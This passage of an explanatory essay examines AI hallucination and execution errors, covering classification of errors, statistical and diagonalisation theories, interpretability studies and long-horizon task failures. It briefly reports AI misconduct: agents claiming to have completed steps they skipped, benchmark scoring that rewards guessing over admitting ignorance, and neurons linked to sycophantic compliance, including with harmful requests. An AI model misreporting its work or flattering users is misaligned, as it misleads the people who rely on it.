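Asking the model to spell the word first might reveal the problem, but it would also change the process, as R1's success suggests. So the answer was certainly a hallucination, but only plausibly an execution error. Checking a claim against the facts is often enough to establish a hallucination, while establishing an execution error takes some evidence about the process.

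An execution error can also occur without a hallucination. A program may detect an impossible value and stop. A model may miscalculate the delay but flag the arithmetic as uncertain. It may also make an error in an intermediate step that the user never sees and still reach the right conclusion.

### The five refund answers

The table applies these tests to the five wrong answers to the refund question.

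| Wrong answer | Hallucination, judging by the output? | Did a step go wrong? | Could a debugger fix it without changing its grounding? | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A language model makes up a 5-hour rule | Yes | No, the rest follows from the made-up rule | No, it needs the real rule | Invented content |
| 2. A language model has the right rule but gets a delay of 2 hours 25 minutes | Yes | Yes, the subtraction | Yes | Execution error |
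| 3. A rule base contains an outdated 4-hour threshold | Yes | No | No, it needs the current rule | Specification error |
| 4. A program ignores the change of date | Only if it reports "not late" instead of stopping | Yes, the subtraction | Yes | Execution error |
| 5. A language model reverses the inequality and a solver applies it | Yes | Yes, the translation | Yes | Execution error in the model, specification error for the solver |

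The rule base with the 4-hour threshold shows why two classes are not enough. Its subtraction and comparison are both right, so there was no execution error. The debugger test would therefore class the old threshold as a hallucination, like the made-up 5-hour rule, because the repair changes what the system is grounded in. But the airline did once have a 4-hour rule, and somebody entered it correctly. The old threshold is better described as a specification error, which is a wrong rule, fact or goal that a system receives and then processes correctly. Updating the rule would fix it, but improving the system's reasoning would not.

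Specification errors also occur in neural systems. If a passenger pastes the old conditions into a chatbot and the chatbot correctly works out that 3 hours 25 minutes is less than 4 hours, the passenger gets the same wrong answer for the same reason.

People may object to calling the rule base's answer a hallucination, and whether it is one depends largely on the reference world. The answer is false under the airline's current conditions, but the system's stored rules fully support it. The table has a "yes" in that row because the working definition covers false claims as well as unsupported ones and is not limited to neural networks.

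The program that ignores the date raises a difficulty about levels, rather like the driver who said "window". At the level of individual instructions, the computer did exactly what the code told it to do. The programmer wrote the wrong instructions, so one could call this a specification error as well. At the level of the refund procedure, the system was supposed to work out the delay and did it wrongly. The table uses the second level, because it allows the same test for a program and a language model. (At the level of instructions, almost every software bug would be a specification error, and only something like a hardware fault would count as an execution error.)

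In the hybrid, the classification depends on which component you examine. The reversed inequality is an execution error by the language model, which had the right conditions in its input, but a specification error for the solver. Testing only the solver would reveal no fault.

None of the five is a planning error. A model would make one if it knew the rule and calculated correctly but decided to compare the limit with the delay on arrival. It would carry out the wrong procedure correctly, but this differs from a specification error because the model chose the procedure itself.

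One could also classify errors by who or what made them. *Architectures of Error* (Chacón Sartori, 2025) does this for code, tracing human errors to the workings of the mind and AI errors to statistical patterns. In this scheme, a typical failure of meaning is a slip in logic or a misunderstanding for a human, and a hallucination for an AI. The scheme may be useful for deciding how to check code from each source, but it is less useful for finding out whether hallucination belongs to one architecture, because much of the answer is already built into the classification. A person can also write an import for a module that does not exist, and the debugger test would give the same result whoever wrote it.

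### "Execution hallucination"

The two terms have also been merged into "execution hallucination". *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of errors in agents, defines this as an agent claiming to have completed part of its task when it has not. The survey then divides execution hallucinations into two types. In the first, the agent chooses a tool that does not exist or is irrelevant. In the second, it calls a tool with incorrect, missing or made-up parameters. Neither type fits the definition well, because an agent can do either without claiming to have completed anything.

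Suppose an agent has to look up a passenger's flight and then call a calculator for the delay. The survey's label would cover all of the following cases:

- The agent calls a refund tool that does not exist. By the debugger test this is a hallucination, since somebody has to replace the tool with a real one.
- It calls a real tool for weather forecasts. This is a poor choice of step, so it is a planning error, unless the agent also states that the tool calculates delays.
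- It reads the departure time correctly as 02:05 but passes 20:05 to the calculator. This is an execution error in copying a value.
- It has no booking number and makes one up. This is a hallucination, because nothing supports the number.

These cases need different fixes. A check against the list of available tools would catch the first but miss the copied time, because that is a valid value for a real tool.

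Lin and colleagues' broader definition of agent hallucination covers "fictitious or erroneous operations" that come from overconfident behaviour. They include perception errors and list a distorted camera lens as one possible cause. Under this definition, a hardware fault can count as a hallucination, so the term no longer helps identify what went wrong.

The label does suit the case in their formal definition. An agent that reports running the calculator when it has not makes a false claim about execution. But this need not involve an execution error in the sense used here, because the agent skipped the step rather than carrying it out wrongly.

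## Why do language models hallucinate, and does the cause lie in neural networks?

Kalai and colleagues give the most detailed explanation of hallucination, a statistical one. In their main example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation covers why a model makes up dates in the first place and why later training does not stop it.

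### Writing is at least as hard as judging

Developers train a *base model* on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. They want the model to give each piece of text a probability close to how often such text occurs. Kalai and colleagues assume, generously, that the training text contains no errors, and ask whether the base model will still produce errors.

They divide all plausible strings of text into a valid set, V, and a set of errors, E. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to strings in E. They then define a second task, Is-It-Valid, in which strings must be classified as valid or as errors. Half the test strings come from the training distribution and half are random members of E.

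Any base model can serve as a sorter. One labels a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of test strings that this method sorts wrongly, then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof follows from the two ways in which sorting can go wrong.

- An error can get a probability above the threshold. The model will then sometimes generate it, which adds directly to err.
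- A valid string can fall below the threshold, although it makes up a real share of the training text. The missing probability must have gone somewhere. Valid strings below the threshold can hold at most |V|/|E| of it between them, so the rest goes to errors, unless the strings above the threshold have more than their share. The term δ measures that last possibility. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to strings above the threshold and the share of training text they make up.

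Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is 1/365, just below the threshold, so the sorter rejects them all. It classifies every error correctly but gets the valid date wrong, which makes err_iiv one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate of 364/365 is slightly higher.

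### Facts that appear once

A model can learn spelling from examples because it follows patterns, but it can reliably get a person's birthday right only if that birthday was in its training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, proved a lower limit on errors about such arbitrary facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* later extended the result to models that receive prompts and can reply "I don't know".

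If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could have memorised the facts that appear once, but their share indicates how many facts the text has missed altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, about 20% of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays were not in the training text. A base model that answers as readily as its training text will guess at these, and nearly every guess will be wrong.

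The exact version for arbitrary facts is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and sr is the number of facts that appear once, divided by N. The 20% is therefore a share of statements in the text, including repeats, not of people. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

The correction terms matter for small collections. With 100 million birthday statements, 364 wrong dates each and δ at 0, a singleton rate of 20% gives a minimum error rate of about 18%. With one million statements, the minimum is under 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient algorithm with δ at 0 whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate, so the minimum cannot be much higher.

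### What the statistical argument depends on

Neurons, layers and tokens do not appear in this argument. Kalai and colleagues state that it does not rely on next-word prediction or on transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Kalai and Vempala likewise describe the statistical cause as "having nothing to do with the transformer LM architecture".

They also apply the framework to trigram models, which need no neural network. These models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two and can be built from a table of word counts. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it cannot distinguish prompts that call for "her mind" from those that call for "his mind". If half the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", any trigram model must get at least half of them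 wrong.

The argument does depend on δ being small, which is a form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Standard pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because when δ is not zero, scaling some probabilities up or down would fit the text better. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining.

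A system can avoid errors by giving up calibration. One that always outputs "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it matches the training text very badly, so δ is large. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator. It answers stored questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations, such as 3 + 8, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

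The statistical cause of hallucination is training a model to reproduce the whole distribution of human text from an incomplete sample. Neural networks are by far the best tool for this, which is why hallucination and neural networks occur together. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a particular architecture can add further errors.

### Why later training leaves guessing in place

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it useful and to reduce falsehoods. The model could learn to say "I don't know" more often at this stage, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models discourage this.

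Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an admission of ignorance. A random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365 and "I don't know" has a score of 0, so guessing is always at least as good. A model that admits doubt will score lower than an otherwise identical model that bluffs. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit but might still rank it below an answer with a falsehood in it. (They propose that wrong answers should lose points.)

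The count of benchmarks shows that the incentive exists, but not how much hallucination it causes, since developers also train models on private data and their own tests.

### The theorem that every model hallucinates

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives a second theoretical argument, with a much broader conclusion. It defines a formal world by a function f that gives the one correct output for each input. A model hallucinates if its output differs from f's on at least one input. The argument assumes only that the model is a total computable function, meaning a procedure that a computer can run and that always finishes with an output.

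The proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and the possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Then define f so that it disagrees with the first model on the first input, with the second model on the second input, and so on down the list. With yes-or-no answers, the start of the table might look like this:

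| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | **yes** | no | yes |
| h₁ | yes | **yes** | no |
| h₂ | no | no | **no** |
| f | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is wrong on at least one input, and a variant of the construction makes each of them wrong on infinitely many. Xu and colleagues conclude that no architecture, training or prompt can eliminate hallucination.

But the proof does not require the rows to be language models. The refund routine from the first section takes an input and returns an output, so it can be h₀, and a pocket calculator can be h₁. The proof still works, and the calculator "hallucinates" relative to a function in which 3 + 8 is something other than 11, though nobody would call it faulty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the proof and describes hallucination as inevitable for "any learning system operating over open-ended domains",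 but the proof does not require the system to learn either.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as any computable map from strings to strings, and proves that there is a set of correct answers on which every such map fails infinitely often. The result therefore applies to rule bases as well as neural networks.

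It also implies very little about how often a system will be wrong. There are infinitely many ways for a coin to land tails 30 or more times before its first head, but the chance of this happening is less than one in a billion. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough correct training data, a suitable learner can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes. The learner in their proof is a lookup table called Rote Memorizer, which stores short questions with their answers and returns an empty string for anything else. The data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. An alphabet of 27 characters allows more than 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, so the proof shows what is possible but doesn't provide a practical method.

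The two theories are compatible. With that much data, almost every question anyone asked would have appeared in training many times, so the singleton rate would be close to zero.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge limits to their theorem. It does not explain errors on problems within a model's computational abilities, and recalling a birthday is surely such a problem. They also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They say the theorem does not apply to models with external knowledge or symbolic reasoning, because these models get information about f from outside their training examples. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, also prove that hallucination is inevitable and describe two "escape routes", one of which involves retrieval.

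The exemption for external knowledge applies only if the outside source tracks f itself, as an airline's live records track its flights. A model joined to a fixed database is still a computable function, so one can construct a new f that the combination gets wrong.

Xu and colleagues also list problems on which language models are bound to fail. One is deciding whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another, which no program can do in every case. A sound solver has the same limit, but it can keep running or stop without an answer, while a language model may give a wrong answer without any caveat.

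### The case against neural networks

Some researchers attribute hallucination to the design of neural networks. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a 2025 NeurIPS position paper, Cummings regards hallucination as inherent to generative AI and quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that language models "can't really be factual". The paper divides AI into symbolic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and neural networks, whose outputs differ every time. It calls for a ban on generative AI in weapons until researchers can model and predict hallucinations.

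This contrast overstates the role of determinism. The variation comes mostly from the random choice of tokens, which developers can turn off. Dasu and colleagues turned it off for 16 of the 17 models they tested, and the models still hallucinated. The rule base with the outdated 4-hour threshold is also deterministic, and it gives the same wrong answer every time, which only makes the error easier to reproduce.

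Cummings also credits traditional machine learning, including computer vision, with highly reliable performance in drones. Much of that technology is neural, so the main target seems to be systems that generate content. (Vision systems have a related problem, though. Cummings describes one that labels a truck as a tank with high confidence.)

A better argument for blaming the architecture is that a language model, unlike a database, does not hold each fact in a separate record. A program can check whether a database record exists before answering, so a language model has to learn some substitute for that check if it is to answer "I don't know" at the right times.

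### A learned check that can misfire

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can substitute familiarity with a name for knowledge about it. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* explains that the model declines unfamiliar questions by default, but that circuits that respond to known names can override this. They sometimes do so wrongly, when a name is familiar enough to suppress "I don't know" but the model lacks the information requested.

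Researchers at Anthropic also produced the error on purpose. The model declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise. When they activated the features for known names, it answered that Batkin plays chess.

This circuit uses a familiar name as a substitute for a known fact. A conventional program would make a similar mistake if it checked that a customer's name was on file and then filled any blank field with a likely value. A competent programmer would avoid that design, but something like it emerged in Claude 3.5 Haiku during training without anyone choosing it. This is a reason to think that learned systems are more prone to hallucination, though other systems can hallucinate too.

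### Neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons* (December 2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues looked for individual neurons associated with hallucination in six open models. They asked a model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered wrongly. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model produced the key words of its answer, then trained a simple classifier to predict hallucination from as few neurons as possible.

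The classifiers needed fewer than 0.1% of the neurons. On new answers to trivia questions, they were right between 70% and 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They usually also worked on biomedical questions and on questions about things that do not exist. The one clear exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy on questions about nonexistent things was 43%, compared with 51% for random neurons.

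The researchers then made these neurons more or less active. In general, more activity made the models more likely to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading documents, give up a correct answer when a user objected and comply with harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply with the user, which sometimes results in a made-up answer. The effect was not steady in every model, and they found that suppressing the neurons alone was not an adequate remedy.

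Classifiers trained on the finished models also predicted hallucination in the corresponding base models, and later training had changed these neurons less than most. This fits the claim that hallucination begins in pretraining. The paper attributes hallucination to both the architecture and the training objective, but its evidence does not distinguish between them. Everything a neural network does involves neurons, so one would expect some to predict hallucination whichever was responsible.

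### Two routes to a wrong answer

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* that hallucination may not be a single process. They grouped a model's internal features into 270 clusters, described what each cluster seems to do, and compared the clusters' activity during truthful and hallucinated answers to two sets of questions.

The first set, TruthfulQA, contains questions that invite common misconceptions. During hallucinated answers to these questions, clusters associated with looking up facts were more active and clusters associated with checking facts were less active. The second set, NQ-Open, contains plain factual questions. During hallucinated answers to these, the lookup clusters were still active but worked together less closely. One cluster, which the researchers labelled "Country Identification", was more active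 during hallucinated answers in the first set and during truthful answers in the second.

Most of this analysis used one small model, Gemma2-2B, and the labels are interpretations of activity patterns. Still, Sun and colleagues had some success using the patterns to tell hallucinated from truthful answers. Averaged over six sets of questions, a randomly chosen hallucination ranked above a randomly chosen truthful answer 68% of the time for the small model and 84% for a larger one, Gemma2-9B-IT. Chance would give 50%. Adjusting the relevant clusters also made both models more accurate.

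The two studies may be compatible. A model could have a general tendency to answer, which the H-Neurons study detected, and several ways of producing wrong content when it answers.

### What larger models fix

If missing facts are an important cause of hallucination, larger models should improve more on tasks with a pattern to learn than on tasks that require knowing an arbitrary fact. Dasu and colleagues found roughly this when they gave their 270 impossible programming requests to 17 open-weight models. Some requests were theoretically impossible, such as one for a program that counts the distinct items in a stream exactly using a fixed amount of memory. Others named a plausible package or feature that does not exist.

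The models hallucinated in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%. The other 15% were sound answers that did not refuse, such as those that corrected a misspelled name. The models could have refused more of the impossible requests without becoming less helpful on possible ones, since they wrongly refused only 1 of 1,547 matched requests that were possible.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Number of models | All impossible requests | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but nonexistent things |
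|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 | 4 | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| 14 to 32 | 8 | 51% | 49% | 71% |
| 80 and over | 5 | 40% | 32% | 61% |

Computer science textbooks explain why certain algorithms cannot exist, and one explanation covers many requests for them. But no rule determines whether somebody has published a package called `dotenv-vault-lite`, so package names are arbitrary facts in much the same sense as birthdays. Nobody had published that package, but 16 of the 17 models treated it as real, and DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest, supplied installation instructions and a security tip.

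The table compares groups of different models, and the larger ones are also newer. The top group dates from 2025 or 2026, and the bottom group from 2023 or 2024. Comparing gpt-oss 20B with gpt-oss 120B is a fairer test of size because they share a training recipe. Both hallucinated on 46% of all requests. The larger model hallucinated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%), but not on nonexistent things (80% against 79%).

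Size does not fully explain hallucination, however. MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion weights, hallucinated on 31% of requests about nonexistent things, far less than the larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The wording of requests also mattered. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests presented as work on internal documentation, but on 43% of those from users who said they were learning the language. Missing knowledge alone cannot explain this gap, which remained when Dasu and colleagues controlled for the type of request. It fits better with a tendency to comply, which seems to have been stronger when a request sounded like approved, routine work.

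### What a hallucination rate divides by

The 54% hallucination rate is for requests that Dasu and colleagues designed to be impossible. The same models hallucinated in 5% of responses to matched requests that were possible. Neither figure is the rate in everyday programming, which depends on how often people ask for things that do not exist.

The rate also depends on what counts as a hallucination, and Dasu and colleagues use a broader definition than the working one. Nearly a fifth of the hallucinations they counted came with a warning, and a few were responses with no usable answer. Without these, the rate would be roughly 43%. The estimate is rough because the AI model that sorted responses into these finer categories agreed with human labels only 67% of the time.

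Older figures vary just as widely. Cummings cites hallucination rates of 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing, 58% for ChatGPT 4 in legal analysis, and 33% to 79% for OpenAI models that were new in 2025. Gao, Chen and colleagues cite the same 28.6%, but say it comes from tests of citations. A model that invents 28.6% of its references may be wrong in a different share of its sentences. These models are also well behind current ones, so the figures are more useful for showing that a rate depends on what it is a percentage of than for estimating how often models hallucinate today.

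## Why do language models fail at procedures they know?

A model can get a sum wrong even when the prompt contains every number and spells out what to do with them. Missing facts can't explain this mistake the way they can explain an invented birthday. Sinha and colleagues isolate errors of this kind with their dictionary task, in which the model looks up a word's value each turn and adds it to a running total.

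### Easy steps, hard sequences

The researchers gave the task to open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs.

Larger models kept going for longer. Storing more facts could not have helped them, since the dictionary supplied everything they needed.

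Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. When models only had to look up values, or only had to add two numbers, they stayed close to perfect over long runs. When they had to add a given number to their own running total, accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look up the number. Models seem to struggle to keep track of a changing value while doing something else.

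Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found something similar with Qwen3-8B. The model processed 400 records per run and had to number them, which only requires adding 1 each time. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, but when Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs. The inserted text had no clear effect on the sums the model calculated within each record.

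Models that search through a set of possible states have the same weakness. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), 92% of first errors came at steps where the model had to record whether a state was new or already visited. The models almost never chose the wrong state to explore next.

### How errors lead to more errors

In the running-total task, accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. This could be because the text grew longer, or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

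Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length does some harm by itself. But the more errors the researchers planted in the history, the more new errors the models made, beyond any they inherited from it. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but they also made more new errors when the history contained planted ones.

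Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in a likely way, and after a series of mistakes, another mistake is a likely continuation.

An inherited error is different because the model performs the step correctly on a wrong value. Serval made one of the model's record numbers 10 too high, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number, adding 1 correctly each time. When Serval put a reminder of the true number before each record, the model returned to the right count within two steps.

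Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons:

- Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and may weaken the habit of continuing whatever came before.
- The software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may treat each turn more independently. In the reasoning that the researchers read, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

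Asking ordinary models to think step by step or to check their previous total did not remove the effect. Deleting older turns helped, which supports the idea that the history caused it. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total, but many tasks depend on older information.

Removing old reasoning can also do harm. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. Software tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them in the right order and carry four numbers through 196 calls. It got the code right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one. Another 71 runs produced none, although some of these were development runs that the researchers aborted.

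The model succeeded far less often when the software removed its earlier reasoning, and moving the same text into the visible reply did not restore its performance. So the model seems to need its reasoning in a particular place, perhaps because of its training.

### How many steps?

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn and still be right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. When models reasoned in writing, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These are 2025 models, which newer ones have since replaced.

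Reasoning helps less when a model has nothing useful to write down. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a long row of the letter *a* separated by commas. The median counting limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Across 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, turning it on did not change the median. Dai and Fan suggest that a model can write a running total beside the step it belongs to, but that identical items give it no way to mark its place. Three models they tested could follow sequences of updates several times longer than their counting limits.

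Longer tasks are still harder for recent models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code that simulates 3D scenes. GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences, though the decline was much smaller when the model ran in Codex CLI, a coding tool. Unlike the running total, this task also requires planning and knowledge of physics, so it does not isolate execution.

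### The horizon formula

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p. It completes H steps without an error with probability p × p × … × p, or p^H. To find how many steps it can complete with a success rate of s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides:

H × ln(p) = ln(s), so H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy, p | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
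| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Improving accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes the achievable task ten times as long, even though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. If the formula held for GPT-5, its 2,176 steps would imply about one error in every 10,000 steps.

The formula assumes that step accuracy is constant and independent of earlier steps, and that the model never corrects an error. Step accuracy was not constant in the experiments, where smaller models got worse over time even with a correct history.

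Self-conditioning breaks the assumption of independence, but only after an error, when the run no longer counts as error-free. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that the formula is too optimistic because an error makes the next step harder. That does not affect the chance of an error-free run, but the paper is right that a rising error rate would make the formula too optimistic.

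Models vary in whether they correct themselves. Serval's model never recovered from the wrong record number without a reminder. In another of Pai and Xian's experiments, a second model did the arithmetic instead of the software tools, and it often noticed and fixed its own mistakes while reasoning.

The formula can greatly overestimate success in practice. In *h1* (2025), a model trained on single school mathematics problems solved 86.8% of them but only 6.7% of sequences of four, where the formula predicts 57% (0.868⁴). The paper concludes that long tasks need abilities that single steps do not.

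Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits badly. They propose that small errors build up in attention, the part of the network that selects which earlier tokens to use, and that the model outputs a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy, a, depends on the task's length, c, a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which errors can plausibly go, q. When q is 2, it reduces to

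a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With r at 0.0001, accuracy stays high for longer than under a constant error rate and then falls faster:

| Length | Accumulating noise | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

The general formula fitted three models well on most of eight repetitive tasks. However, Raju and Netrapalli did not observe the noise inside the models, and a version with different assumptions about how errors add up fitted about as well. The results are therefore better evidence that errors accumulate than that they accumulate exactly as the formula assumes.

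### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The same question was at the centre of a public argument in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on puzzles including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, or 7 moves for 3 disks and 255 for 8.

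Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero from about 8 disks. Around that point their reasoning also became shorter, although they were well below their token limits. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general reasoning abilities, and their paper's title, "The Illusion of Thinking", encouraged the stronger reading that the models could not reason at all.

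Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments were at fault. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus, an AI model, with most of the writing.) The reply makes three main objections:

- Long solutions approach the limit on a model's output, and models sometimes stop early, remarking that the list would be too long.
- Another puzzle, River Crossing, has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three, so the models had failed at something impossible.
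- When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though there were few trials.

The objection that some River Crossing cases were unsolvable was correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticised these cases, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them from a revised version of their paper.

The objection about output limits is weaker. Lawsen calculates that a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to solve 12 or 13 disks, and accepts that most models failed before 9. In the revised paper, the first wrong move with 8 disks came at around move 40 of 255. Stopping early would leave the list of moves incomplete, but it would not produce an illegal move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with no output cut off, and concluded that token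 limits were not the main constraint.

Sinha and colleagues offer a third reading, that the models had the right plan, since they followed it for many moves, but then failed to execute it. Raju and Netrapalli tested this more directly. They gave models a simple rule for choosing which disk to move and labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would not work. The rule is to write the move number in binary and find the last 1, whose place from the right gives the disk. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, with its last 1 third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The models still failed on long sequences, and their accuracy followed the curve for accumulating noise.

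Execution errors are therefore the best explanation for the Tower of Hanoi failures, but they don't explain every result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and made its first error at around move 4. Small errors have little chance to build up in so few moves, so a planning failure is more likely. The model also made its first Tower of Hanoi error earlier with 12 disks than with 10, which we wouldn't expect if the chance of error per move were fixed.

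The dispute is partly about what counts as reasoning. Lawsen treats writing out hundreds of moves as little more than typing, and takes the models' correct programs as proof that they understood the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues count following a procedure reliably as part of reasoning, and note that models have probably seen standard programs for these puzzles in training. Both sides' results are compatible with a model that can write down a procedure and still fail to carry it out.

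### How a network adds two numbers

A network can add without carrying a 1, regardless of how it describes its method. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the total at about 92, and the other finds the last digit, 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

Other models use similar methods. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) describes a model in which some components estimate the size of the answer and others compute its exact remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10.

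Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by rotating these points like the hands of a clock. For example, the last digit of 6 + 9 can be found on a clock face with ten hours, where 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5.

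A system like this can make errors that we would not expect from schoolbook addition. If the rough estimate for 36 + 59 were 89 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is exactly 10 too low. Dai and Fan observed a similar pattern when models counted. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 wrong counts beyond its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the task was counting rather than addition, and the error may have occurred in the model's written reasoning.

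A model can also learn a method that consistently fails on certain inputs, like a program with a bug. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) cites a small network, trained to add five-digit numbers, that failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry passes through one digit after another.

Networks can learn reusable procedures that nobody wrote. In *Assign and Add* (2026), for example, a small trained model appears to use the same circuit to add two numbers whether they are written out or stored under variable names. But if Claude 3.5 Haiku gets a sum wrong without showing any working, saying that it forgot to carry is misleading, because it may have had no carrying step.

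Writing out the steps gives a model a procedure that people can check line by line, although circuits like these still produce each line. It can also make the model's errors more regular. Gemini 2.5 Pro's addition errors fit Raju and Netrapalli's formula only when the prompt made the model work through the digits by a fixed method. The researchers suspect that, without such a prompt, the model switches between methods as the numbers get longer.

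### Is a wrong step different from a wrong fact?

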